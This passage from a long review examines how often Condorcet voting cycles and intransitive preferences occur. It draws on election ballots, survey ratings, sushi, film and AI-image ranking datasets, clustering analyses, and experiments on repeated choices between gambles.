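Feld and Grofman explain this by cancelling opposite rankings. A voter who ranks three options ABC and one who ranks them CBA have no net effect on the majority between any pair of options, so majorities depend only on the rankings left after all such voters are removed in pairs. There is no cycle among the three options if the remaining rankings are single-peaked, or if more than half of the remaining voters share one ranking. With more options, the same test must hold for every set of three. The voters who produce the result can differ from set to set, and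 so can the line along which the options are ordered.

A small minority that shares one ranking can determine the majority order of a large electorate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 voters hold the ranking ABC and the other 9,500 rank the options at random. On each pair, the random voters typically produce a margin of about 100 votes in one direction or the other, while the minority adds 500 votes in its own direction, so the majority order will almost certainly be ABC. Feld and Grofman suggest that something similar happens when newspapers and politicians keep describing candidates as left or right. Voters only have to be slightly more likely than chance to see the candidates in that order. But if several small groups each order the candidates along a different line, their combined preferences may contain cycles.

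### How often researchers find cycles

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, so the evidence on cycles comes from ranked ballots and from surveys in which people rate several candidates. Adrian van Deemen reviewed the older studies in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014) and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. According to Song's *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (2021), that review covered 47 studies of 265 elections between 1955 and 2010, and most of the studies dealt with only a few elections each. In a 2006 review of the evidence, Gehrlein concluded that cycles had clearly occurred in actual elections but did not seem to be widespread.

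The newest counts are much larger. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) collected ranked ballots to test a new voting method and checked how many of the elections had a Condorcet winner.

- Their American set has 538 contests, of which 510 are for public office between 2004 and 2024 and 28 are officer elections of the American Psychological Association. Two had no Condorcet winner.
- Their Scottish set has 1,070 council elections and includes nearly all of those held in 2012, 2017 and 2022. Fourteen had no Condorcet winner.
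- Their Australian set has 328 state and mayoral elections from New South Wales and Victoria. All had a Condorcet winner.

In total, 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8 percent) had no Condorcet winner. The elections averaged between five and seven candidates. If very many voters ranked the candidates at random, about 25 percent of elections with five candidates and 37 percent of those with seven would have no Condorcet winner, so the observed rate is far below chance.

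These counts only approximate cycle rates, because they leave out loops among lower-placed candidates and because an exact tie can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner. For two of the fourteen Scottish elections, Todd and Volić report a tie under a rule that picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, so those two may not be cycles.

The figure also depends on which elections are included. A candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first beats every other candidate head-to-head, so including one-sided contests lowers the share of elections without a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) considers only contests in which nobody won a majority in the first round, and it still finds that the official winner was almost always the Condorcet winner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*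 (2023) reports 13 elections without a Condorcet winner among 1,171, most of them for several seats at once. Those elections probably overlap with the Scottish set, so the two counts should not be added.

Both American cycles were close. In Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021, where about 10,000 people voted, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. There would have been no cycle if eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead. In the 2022 election for the Oakland school board, the smallest margin was 46 votes. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls this the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank all the candidates. Many ballots are incomplete even where full rankings are allowed, and the paper's analysis assumes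 that people who ranked only one candidate were indifferent between the others.

Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free voting website, with quite different results. About 26 percent had no Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. With so few voters, exact ties are common and chance can easily reverse a small majority, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the wider public would have a cycle. It is still below the roughly 45 percent expected if very many voters ranked nine options at random.

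Surveys make it possible to study elections that don't use ranked ballots. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used post-election surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated parties last. They left out elections with ratings for only two candidates, which excluded most American presidential elections.

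Among 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, only the Peruvian presidential election of 2011 had no Condorcet winner because of a cycle. Weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed that cycle. A search for cycles below the winner found 5 cyclic triples among 8,099, or 0.06 percent. Redrawing each survey's respondents 10,000 times to allow for sampling error produced no cycles at the top in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections.

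Song obtained a similar figure from 1,022 German surveys conducted between 1977 and 2019, in which people rated between 4 and 21 politicians. Of 181,579 triples of politicians, 206 (0.11 percent) were cyclic, including some in which one pair was tied. The triples are far from independent, because each politician belongs to many triples and often appears in many surveys.

Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a preference cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Barbaro and Kurella name only two national elections from the earlier literature that probably had a cycle: the Danish election of 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016.

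### What keeps the cycles away

Song's surveys suggest one reason for the low rate. Among 41,512 pairs of politicians with different median ratings, the one with the lower median won the majority comparison only 213 times. Median ratings put politicians in a single order, and cycles will be rare if majorities nearly always follow that order. But a median doesn't show how much individual voters disagree, and two politicians with medians of 1 and 2 may both have devoted supporters and bitter opponents.

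Barbaro and Kurella emphasise ideology. Respondents rated parties lower the further those parties were from their own position on the left–right scale, and they ranked centrist parties last less often than the parties on either side. However, a single left–right line fits the ratings only approximately. Two independent dimensions were enough to account for the ratings in 34 percent of elections, and three were enough in another 49 percent.

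The Dutch election of 2017 shows how approximate single-peakedness can prevent a cycle even when the margins are tiny. Among 938 respondents, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 8. For a cycle to form while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks, both of these results would have to be reversed. The only complete ranking that helps reverse both puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Just 50 respondents held it, because few people on either side put D66, the centrist party, last. Adding respondents with other rankings would usually help reverse one result while strengthening the other.

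### Cycles in divided electorates

Neither Todd and Volić nor Barbaro and Kurella measure how divided each electorate was and compare this with its cycles. But individual elections show that a deeply divided electorate can still have a clear majority order. In Switzerland in 2011, the national-conservative Swiss People's Party won the most votes, yet in the survey it lost every pairwise comparison with another party. A party can do both only if it has a large group of supporters and most other voters rank it low. The survey still had a Condorcet winner. A single model that followed the majority order would rank last the party that the largest group of voters chose.

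Germany's 2017 election followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The far-right AfD lost every pairwise comparison but won 12.5 percent of the vote and became the third-largest group in parliament. In Canada, the Bloc Québécois, which seeks votes only in Quebec, came last in all six elections that Barbaro and Kurella list, from 1997 to 2019. The cycle test does not detect this faction, even though its location is known.

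In 2022, Alaska used ranked ballots in a special election for Congress between the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first, but Todd and Volić confirm that he would have beaten either of the others head to head. One would expect this result if voters were spread along a line, with many towards the ends and Begich in the middle. Since majorities preferred Begich to each rival, there was no cycle.

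Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, come closest to directly comparing united and divided groups. They drew 10,000 random samples of various sizes from each of eight national election surveys from Germany, France and the United States, with three parties or candidates apiece. They recorded how often a sample had a cycle and how often its majority order matched that of the full survey.

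French communists in 1988 were very united, and about 53 percent ranked three presidential candidates the same way. Samples of three communists had the correct majority order more than 76 percent of the time, and none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle. West German voters in 1976 were much less united. Samples of three had a cycle only 2 percent of the time, less than half the null rate of 5.6 percent, but they had the correct majority order only 11 percent of the time and the correct winner 46 percent of the time. Three wrong orders were each at least twice as likely as the right one. In samples of 2,000, cycles had practically vanished, but the winner was still correct only about 81 percent of the time.

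So both groups had few cycles, but they differed in how well a few members could represent the rest. The cycle rate does not measure this problem. A panel of three or five raters may produce a ranking without cycles that a different panel from the same population would contradict. Regenwetter and colleagues found that this kind of error was more common than cycles in every electorate and subgroup they studied, except where both were close to zero.

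## Sushi, film and image rankings

Zhu and colleagues compared their designers with raters in three older datasets, which contain rankings of sushi, ratings of films and rankings of AI-generated images. In all three, cycles were rarer than random rankings would produce, as they were among the designers, whose cycle rates ranged from 0.062 to 0.150 across the nine criteria. If a low cycle rate means that raters form no factions, the people who ranked sushi and rated films shouldn't form any either. Statisticians have looked for groups in the sushi and film data, mostly using thousands of individual records, so their results can be used to test this inference.

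### From large datasets to panels of five

About 5,000 people across Japan each ranked the same ten kinds of sushi. Zhu and colleagues drew 500 panels of five people, chose 40 random sets of four kinds for each panel, and kept each person's ranking of the four. The resulting 20,000 samples overlap heavily because ten kinds of sushi make only 210 different sets of four.

MovieLens is a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Zhu and colleagues kept the 100 films with the most ratings, drew users who had rated enough of the same films, and ranked four films by each user's ratings, producing 24,000 samples. Many users must have given two of the four films the same rating, but the description of the procedure includes no rule for ties. Breaking ties at random would lower agreement and add cycles, while breaking them by the films' positions in a list would make users seem to agree where they had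 no preference.

HPSv2 is a dataset of human preferences among AI-generated images. Its test set has 400 prompts, and ten people ranked the images for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues used only the four generators with the best average rank out of nine, and kept the same four for every prompt. The fifth-best generator was more than two places behind. For each prompt, they drew five of the ten raters 50 times, which gave another 20,000 samples. Including the weaker generators would probably have produced even fewer cycles, because most people rank a clearly worse image below a better one.

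| Data | Mean tau | Cycle rate | Upper limit with one shared ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.144 | 0.107 | 0.13 |
| Films | 0.216 | 0.146 | 0.08 |
| Images | 0.302 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| Random rankings | 0 | 0.211 | 0.28 |

The last column gives the average number of cyclic triples per panel in a Mallows model with four items, five raters, and noise set to match each row's mean tau. The model's cycle rate cannot exceed this average. For example, if each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, two raters have an expected tau of 0.22. Each of the two triples of consecutive items is cyclic with probability 0.028, and each of the two triples that skip an item is cyclic with probability 0.012, so a panel has 0.080 cyclic triples on average.

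The sushi rate is compatible with one shared ordering of this kind. The film rate is nearly twice the limit, and the image rate is slightly above it. Film viewers also produced more cycles than sushi eaters although they agreed more with one another, whereas the model predicts fewer cycles when agreement is higher.

Either factions or differences between sets of items could explain the extra cycles. Suppose that a third of the film sets have an obvious order, with a tau of 0.65 and almost no cycles, and that people rank the other two-thirds at random. The mean tau would then be about 0.22 and the cycle rate about 0.14, even without factions. Zhu and colleagues compare the three datasets only with random rankings, and all three cycle rates are well below that baseline.

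### Clusters of sushi eaters

*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) fitted mixtures of Mallows models to the 5,000 sushi rankings, with a separate noise level for each cluster of people. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to a cluster, favouring clusters whose central ranking is close to that person's ranking, and then re-estimates the clusters from their members. It measures closeness with the footrule distance, which adds up how many places each item moves between two rankings.

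To choose the number of clusters, Vitelli and colleagues fitted models with one to ten clusters and compared the total distance between people's rankings and the centres of their clusters. This total usually falls with every added cluster, so analysts look for an elbow, a point after which it falls much more slowly. Vitelli and colleagues saw one at six clusters, each with between 11 and 28 percent of the population. Fatty tuna ranked first in four clusters, shrimp in one and sea urchin in one. The largest cluster had the most variation around its central ranking.

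In *BayesMallows* (2019), Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, report that its results differ somewhat from the new ones because the function that drew the cluster sizes had a bug. This time they chose five clusters, though they describe the elbow as "not clear-cut".

The bug may not explain the whole change, because the two analyses made different assumptions about cluster sizes. The prior in the 2014 analysis was equivalent to adding 5,000 imaginary people divided equally among the clusters, which makes the estimated sizes more equal. The 2019 analysis used the software's default, which adds only ten imaginary people to each cluster.

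The five central rankings from Sørensen and colleagues let us check whether such clusters would produce many cycles. Suppose a panel has one person from each cluster, and each person holds exactly their cluster's central ranking. Majorities then form a cycle, preferring shrimp to sea eel, sea eel to tuna, and tuna to shrimp, each by three votes to two. But only 4 of the panel's 120 triples are cyclic, and only 25 of the 210 possible sets of four contain a cyclic triple.

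The cycle rate is 25/210, or 0.119, well below the chance rate of 0.211, and the mean tau is +0.26. Five people from five different clusters would appear to share one ordering by Zhu and colleagues' criterion.

The clusters disagree most sharply about sea urchin, which two rank second and three rank last. On this panel, sea urchin loses to fatty tuna five to zero and to every other kind of sushi three to two. In any set without fatty tuna, each person ranks sea urchin either first or last, the pattern that Feld and Grofman call polarisation. Five people cannot split more evenly than three to two, but this disagreement cannot create a cycle, and sea urchin is in no cyclic triple.

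Real panels are noisier than this one, and some clusters will appear twice while others are missing. The observed sushi cycle rate of 0.107 is therefore not evidence for these five clusters. A single shared ordering with noise would produce a similar rate, so the rate does not help to choose between the two explanations.

### Groups from pooled counts

In *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026) tried to find groups without using individual rankings. They reduced the 5,000 rankings to a ten-by-ten table of the percentage of people who preferred each kind of sushi to each other kind. They then looked for a few rankings, each assigned a share of the population, that together reproduce the table as closely as possible.

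Suppose 60 percent of people rank A above B under the method's proposal, but the figure in the table is 65 percent. The error on that pair is then 0.05. The total error is the sum of these differences over all 45 pairs of sushi, and the fit is 100 percent when the total error is zero.

| Groups | Total error | Fit | Error removed by the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.390 | 65.8% | |
| 2 | 4.253 | 90.6% | 72% |
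| 3 | 2.162 | 95.2% | 49% |
| 4 | 1.210 | 97.3% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.734 | 98.4% | 39% |

Aledo and colleagues chose four groups because they judged that the error curve flattens noticeably beyond four. The largest group, 40.7 percent of the population, favours fatty tuna, tuna and tuna rolls. The next, at 30.9 percent, also puts fatty tuna first but ranks sea urchin, egg and sea eel higher. A third group, at 17.7 percent, puts fatty tuna last, and the remaining 10.7 percent prefer salmon roe and shrimp.

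The evidence for exactly four groups is weak, because the fourth group removes 44 percent of the remaining error and the fifth removes nearly as much, 39 percent. In one of the artificial populations that Aledo and colleagues built with three groups, the third group removed 86 percent of the remaining error and the fourth only 26 percent. They warn, however, that noise can make the elbow in the error curve less distinct.

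Noise causes a more serious problem, because this method gives every member of a group the same ranking and can only account for individual variation by adding groups. In the earlier Mallows example with three items, each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, so about 67 percent of people prefer A to B, 67 percent prefer B to C, and 76 percent prefer A to C. With one group, the method's best fit is to give everyone the ranking ABC, for a total error of 0.90.

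The best two-group solution assigns ABC to two-thirds of people and CBA to one-third. It cuts the total error by 89 percent, to 0.10, a sharper elbow than any in the sushi data. But this population has a single shared ordering, and fewer than 5 percent of its members hold CBA.

The group that ranks fatty tuna last may be an artefact of this kind. Aledo and colleagues describe it as a counterweight to the dominant trend. Fatty tuna ranks sixth or higher in all five clusters that Sørensen and colleagues found in the individual rankings.

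### Different groupings with the same fit

Pooled counts can hide groups, as the constructed panels showed, and can also fit several different sets of groups. Aledo and colleagues analyze this mathematically by treating every ranking as a corner of a geometric solid and every mixture of rankings as a point in or on it. If the observed percentages correspond to a point inside the solid, more than one mixture produces them exactly.

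In one of their examples, 70 percent of people prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer A to C, and 40 percent prefer B to C. Their mixture of four rankings, in the middle column below, fits these percentages exactly, but so does the mixture in the last column.

| Ranking | Published mixture | Alternative mixture |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 10% | 30% |
| ACB | 60% | 40% |
| BAC | 10% | 10% |
| BCA | 20% | 0 |
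| CBA | 0 | 20% |

In the published mixture, a fifth of people rank B first and A last. In the alternative mixture, nobody holds that ranking, and a fifth of people hold the reverse of ABC. No amount of further pooled data could distinguish the two mixtures, but a small sample of complete rankings could.

The sushi model with four groups does not fit perfectly, so one grouping could be better than all the others. To find it, Aledo and colleagues ran an approximate search from 20 random starting points for each number of groups, then used the elbow to choose the number. This selects a grouping with a low error, but it doesn't show that very different groupings would fit noticeably worse. Testing this would require searching for the most different grouping whose error is almost as low.

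Aledo and colleagues got more encouraging results on artificial data. The method accurately recovered the sizes of the groups when they asked for the correct number of groups. When they asked for four groups in a population that had two equal ones, it divided people into groups of about 40, 39, 11 and 10 percent. These tests support the method where distinct groups exist, but sushi eaters may not form distinct groups.

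### Why the number of groups varies

The results of six, five and four groups measure different quantities. A cluster in a Mallows mixture includes people who depart from its central ranking, so one broad cluster can replace several exact rankings. The method for pooled counts allows no variation within groups, but it only has to reproduce 45 percentages, whereas the Mallows mixtures have to account for 5,000 complete rankings. The choice of distance measure also affects the result, because measures differ in how much weight they give to moving one item from first place to last.

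Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, treat the number of groups as another unknown instead of looking for an elbow. They start with a Poisson distribution for the number of groups beyond the first, with a mean the analyst chooses, and update it with the data. A separate setting controls whether the groups are expected to be similar in size or very unequal. They warn that such settings can strongly influence the result.

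Their model also uses more information about each person. The sushi survey asked people to rate the items on a five-point scale as well as rank them, although many rated only a few. The model gives each class of people a quality score for every item, and these scores determine both their rankings and their ratings. Two groups with the same order of preference may therefore need separate classes if one gives much higher ratings. More classes in this model do not necessarily mean that people disagree more about which sushi is best.

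Pearce and Erosheva cite a result that models of this type identify the true number of groups as the sample grows. This result applies only if people belong to a fixed number of groups and behave as the model assumes. If tastes vary continuously, there is no true number to find, and a larger sample may justify dividing the population into more groups.

An elbow can also appear where there are no groups. Suppose people are spread evenly along a line, from those who like the mildest food to those who like the richest. Going from one cluster to two equal ones halves the average distance to the nearest centre. A third cluster reduces it by another 17 percent of the original distance, a fourth by 8 percent and a fifth by 5 percent, so the curve flattens after three or four clusters.

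Some of the evidence does favour distinct groups of sushi eaters. Vitelli and colleagues found that most people could be assigned to one cluster with high probability, whereas continuous variation should leave many people on the borders. However, these probabilities come from the analysis with the software error, and they assume that the clusters exist. The division over sea urchin is more robust because it appears in both the original and the corrected analysis. But it concerns only one item, and two large clusters could simply summarise the ends of a single taste that varies from strong liking to strong disliking.

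The lack of a clear elbow and the changing number of clusters are easier to explain if tastes vary continuously, or if there are groups with blurred boundaries. A fair test would compare a mixture model with one that places each person on one or more continuous scales, and test both on choices left out of the fitting. For many practical purposes, a developer could use clusters that don't correspond to real types of people, provided that they improve predictions.

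### Predicting choices by film viewers

Vitelli and colleagues also analysed a MovieLens dataset with about 6,000 users and the 200 most-rated films. Each user had rated about 30 of these films on average. They converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, so a user who gave a film four stars was taken to prefer it to every film they gave three or fewer. They fitted models with 1 to 15 clusters, and the measure of misfit had two possible elbows, at five and eleven clusters.

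To choose between five and eleven clusters, the researchers set aside one film for each user and tried to predict whether that user had preferred it to another film. The median probability the model gave the correct answer was 0.82 with five clusters and 0.80 with eleven. The five-cluster model correctly predicted the preferred film for 88 percent of users. Equal ratings don't show a preference, so the test leaves out many of the closest comparisons.

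Vitelli and colleagues interpret the lower figure for eleven clusters as slight overfitting. But this comparison did not include a one-cluster model, so it does not measure how much the clusters help. The model also uses each user's other ratings, which could explain much of its accuracy.

A simulation in the same paper does include this comparison. Vitelli and colleagues created 200 artificial raters in three groups, each with its own central ranking of 15 items. Every rater compared about 20 of the 105 possible pairs, and the models had to predict preferences that did not follow from those answers.

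| Clusters in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 3, the true number | 79.1% |
| 5 | 79.0% |

Recognising the groups therefore improved accuracy by only about four percentage points, even though the groups were real by construction. The one-cluster model did well partly because it combines the shared ranking with each rater's own answers. A mixture might have a larger advantage over an aggregate model that gives everybody the same prediction. Using five clusters instead of three made almost no difference, so accurate predictions don't show that the number of clusters is correct.

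For sushi, the two figures in the improvement in fit from 65.8 to 97.3 percent measure different things. The first is the share of all pairwise preferences in the survey that match the best single ranking. The second is how closely four groups reproduce the pooled percentages. The increase is therefore not a gain in predictive accuracy. Since the pooled data do not identify which group anyone belongs to, the best prediction for an unknown person is still the choice that most people made. The groups can improve on that prediction only once the person has ranked some sushi.

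## Repeated choices between gambles

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently, so a circular set of answers from one person could come from a circular preference, a mistake or a change of mind. Psychologists have used gambles to try to tell these explanations apart, because they can adjust the prizes and chances precisely and ask about the same pair dozens of times.

### Tversky's five gambles

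Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wanted to know whether he could reliably produce circular preferences, rather than how common they are. He used these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

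The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a wheel, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and take the better chance. Anyone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a.

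In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard students largely followed this pattern. Tversky kept those eight for five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers.

Because the students' answers varied, Tversky counted a person as preferring A to B if they chose A more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time.

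Six of the eight students violated the condition, always in the predicted direction, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant. The first student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. Another student described the rule almost exactly in an interview but did not think it would lead to circular choices.

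Tversky selected the eight participants for this pattern, so the six-out-of-eight result doesn't show how common it is. Among 36 new students, 13 met his screening criterion with the same gambles, and only 6 did when he doubled the steps between the gambles' chances of winning.

Other researchers disputed the statistics. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, write that the result remained controversial because the analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. According to Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one student.

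### One person as a panel

The condition itself also has a problem. Taking the majority of one person's answers on 20 occasions is the same calculation as taking the majority of 20 people's, so it can create a loop in the same way.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. The adviser chooses the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) two times in three, the library over the coffee shop (C) two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. She teaches next to A on Mondays, next to B on Wednesdays and next to C on Fridays, and always picks the place closer to her classroom. Her rankings on the three days are therefore ABC, BCA and CAB, the same as in Condorcet's panel, with days in place of raters. Her choices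 over the week violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences on each day are transitive.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If a person has a consistent ranking on every occasion, but not necessarily the same one, then any three options must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For a single ranking, each probability is 0 or 1. The left side could exceed 1 only if the ranking put A above B and B above C but did not put A above C, which is impossible. For a mixture of rankings, the left side is an average of its values for the individual rankings, so it cannot exceed 1 either.

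| Ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BCA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The adviser is exactly at the limit. The other three rankings, CBA, ACB and BAC, each give 0, so the left side is the share of occasions on which the person holds ABC, BCA or CAB. The same inequality must hold for any relabeling of the options.

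A second adviser chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of consistent rankings can produce these choices, because it would have to rank A above C at least 80 percent of the time.

For Tversky's first student, the highest value for any three gambles is 1.15. With 20 answers per pair, that is only about one standard error above the limit. Two other students reach 1.35, more than two standard errors above it, but these are the highest values among eight students with ten sets of three gambles each.

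Regenwetter and colleagues applied a formal test of the inequalities to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations at a rate of about 5 percent, which a test at the 5 percent level would produce by chance if nobody violated the inequalities. They concluded that preferences are generally transitive, even for options designed to elicit circular choices.

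They also object to using the number of cycles as a measure of inconsistency. Suppose someone compares every pair of 102 items, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher-numbered item in all but one pair. If the exception is preferring item 0 to item 2, there is one cyclic triple. If it is preferring item 0 to item 101, there are 100, although changing a single answer would restore a perfect order in either case.

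Birnbaum (2021) shows in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that the triangle inequality can mislead in both directions. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third, and ranks them A, B, C the rest of the time. The person then prefers A to B, B to C and A to C two-thirds of the time each. These figures satisfy both tests, even though the person's preferences are circular two-thirds of the time.

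Conversely, a person may always rank the options ABC but make errors on 10 percent of choices between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C. This produces exactly the second adviser's percentages. The error rate is highest for the two options furthest apart in the order, which would be odd if the options differed only in quality. It is more plausible with gambles, because a and e differ substantially in both prize and chance, and weighing prize against chance may be difficult.

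### Errors and changes of mind

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their gambles on a mathematical paradox in which each option will probably pay more than the next, and the last will probably pay more than the first. In one set, X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more therefore has circular preferences.

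A hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between each pair of gambles in 11 sets of three, then made the same choices again after a distracting task. In the set above, 59 percent of students gave circular answers the first time and 60 percent the second. In a control set, the rates were 8 and 4 percent. The other nine sets had rates of 11 to 35 percent, which are hard to interpret because choosing at random would give 25 percent.

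The set with X, Y and Z is much stronger evidence. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, prove that a person who draws a new consistent ranking for every choice can produce a loop at most a third of the time. In this set, 26 percent of the students gave the same loop on both occasions, compared with the 3 percent expected from coin flips and at most 9 percent from independently drawn rankings. The most common loop ran in the opposite direction from the one students would produce by picking the gamble more likely to win.

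A group experiment with two repetitions can't show whether a few people have circular preferences consistently or many have them occasionally. Birnbaum therefore tested 22 people with gambles from the same design, presenting each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions.

His true-and-error model assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same during a short session, so if they answer the same question differently within it, one of the answers must be an error. With an error rate of *e*, the two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so if 18 percent of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10 percent. Disagreement between sessions can also come from a change of mind. For example, suppose someone truly prefers X in half the sessions, at random, and makes errors 10 percent of the time. Their repeated answers will agree 82 percent of the time within a session but only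 50 percent between sessions.

Repeating the choices also helps identify circular preferences. A person with the true order XYZ and an error rate of 10 percent on each pair gives circular answers 9 percent of the time, but gives the same loop twice in a session less than 1 percent of the time. A person with a truly circular preference and the same error rate repeats that loop 53 percent of the time.

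Birnbaum found significant evidence that 7 of the 22 participants had circular preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence of changing their true preferences. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more often between sessions that were further apart, and this correlation was significant for 15. This suggests that preferences drift, whereas some earlier tests assumed that each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution.

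If true preferences stay fixed within a session, the result of seven out of 22 shows that errors and changes of mind don't account for all individual cycles. It doesn't show how common circular preferences are in ordinary choices, because Butler and Pogrebna designed the gambles to elicit them.

### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to make easy choices faster and with fewer errors, so a fast choice suggests a strong preference at that moment.

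The adviser with three classrooms shows why this information helps. Suppose her first and second choices are as far apart in value as her second and third. On the two days when she prefers A to B, they are adjacent in her ranking. On the day when she prefers B to A, B is first and A is last. Her preference is then twice as strong, so she should give this less frequent answer faster. On average over the three days, she values A and B equally, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

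More generally, her margins for A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to zero on any given day. Their averages therefore also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. If response times show that all three averages are positive, a mixture of consistent preferences can't be the explanation.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a person prefers A to B if, for every time limit, they chose A at least as often as B within that limit. This condition guarantees that the average strength of preference does not favour B, provided that the noise averages zero and stronger preferences produce faster answers. The noise can otherwise have any distribution and can differ between pairs. The adviser's choices do not meet the condition, because her fastest answers are all for the option she chooses less often.

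They applied this method to two existing datasets:

- In an experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015), 60 people made each of 20 choices 12 times in each of four conditions, which varied the display and the time limit.
- In an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people in a brain scanner made each of ten choices 20 times, with four seconds to answer.

| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
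|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Possible cycles in which response times established every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those that were circular | 19.2% | 13.8% |

The possible cycles include loops of four and five gambles as well as three, so these percentages are not comparable with the share of panels that contain a cycle. The first and last rows show similar rates of circularity, although the last row excludes every case where noise might have reversed a preference. In a simpler check, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that 54 percent of the violations in the first dataset and 90 percent in the second consisted entirely of fast choices, which are the least likely to be errors.

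The most common loops often involved a series of small trade-offs that people reversed when they faced a large one. In the Kalenscher data, some participants gave up three percentage points of their chance of winning for another $25 three times in a row, then gave up $75 to regain the nine points, as Tversky predicted. The most common three-gamble loop in the Davis-Stober data was the opposite. Participants preferred the better chance in the small trade-offs and the larger prize in the large one.

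Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim to have settled the debate, but their conclusion depends on faster choices reliably indicating stronger preferences. A person who quickly picks the larger prize out of habit would seem to prefer it strongly. Their theorem also concerns exact choice frequencies and response-time distributions, while the datasets contain only 12 or 20 answers per pair and condition, so some of the cycles could be due to sampling error.

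Estimates of how many people have circular preferences vary with the method. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention two earlier analyses of the Kalenscher data. In one, models that allow circular preferences best described 7 of the 30 participants, and in the other, such a model fit 14 well. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compares accounts in which people trade one attribute against another with accounts in which they do not.

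### Few cycles without a stable preference

Rubinstein and Segal ask how often people would produce cycles if they had no stable preferences. In their main model, a person compares two gambles by imagining one outcome of each and choosing the gamble with the better outcome. For the next pair, the person imagines new outcomes for both gambles. They call this procedure random sampling and prove that, with three gambles, it produces a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30 percent.

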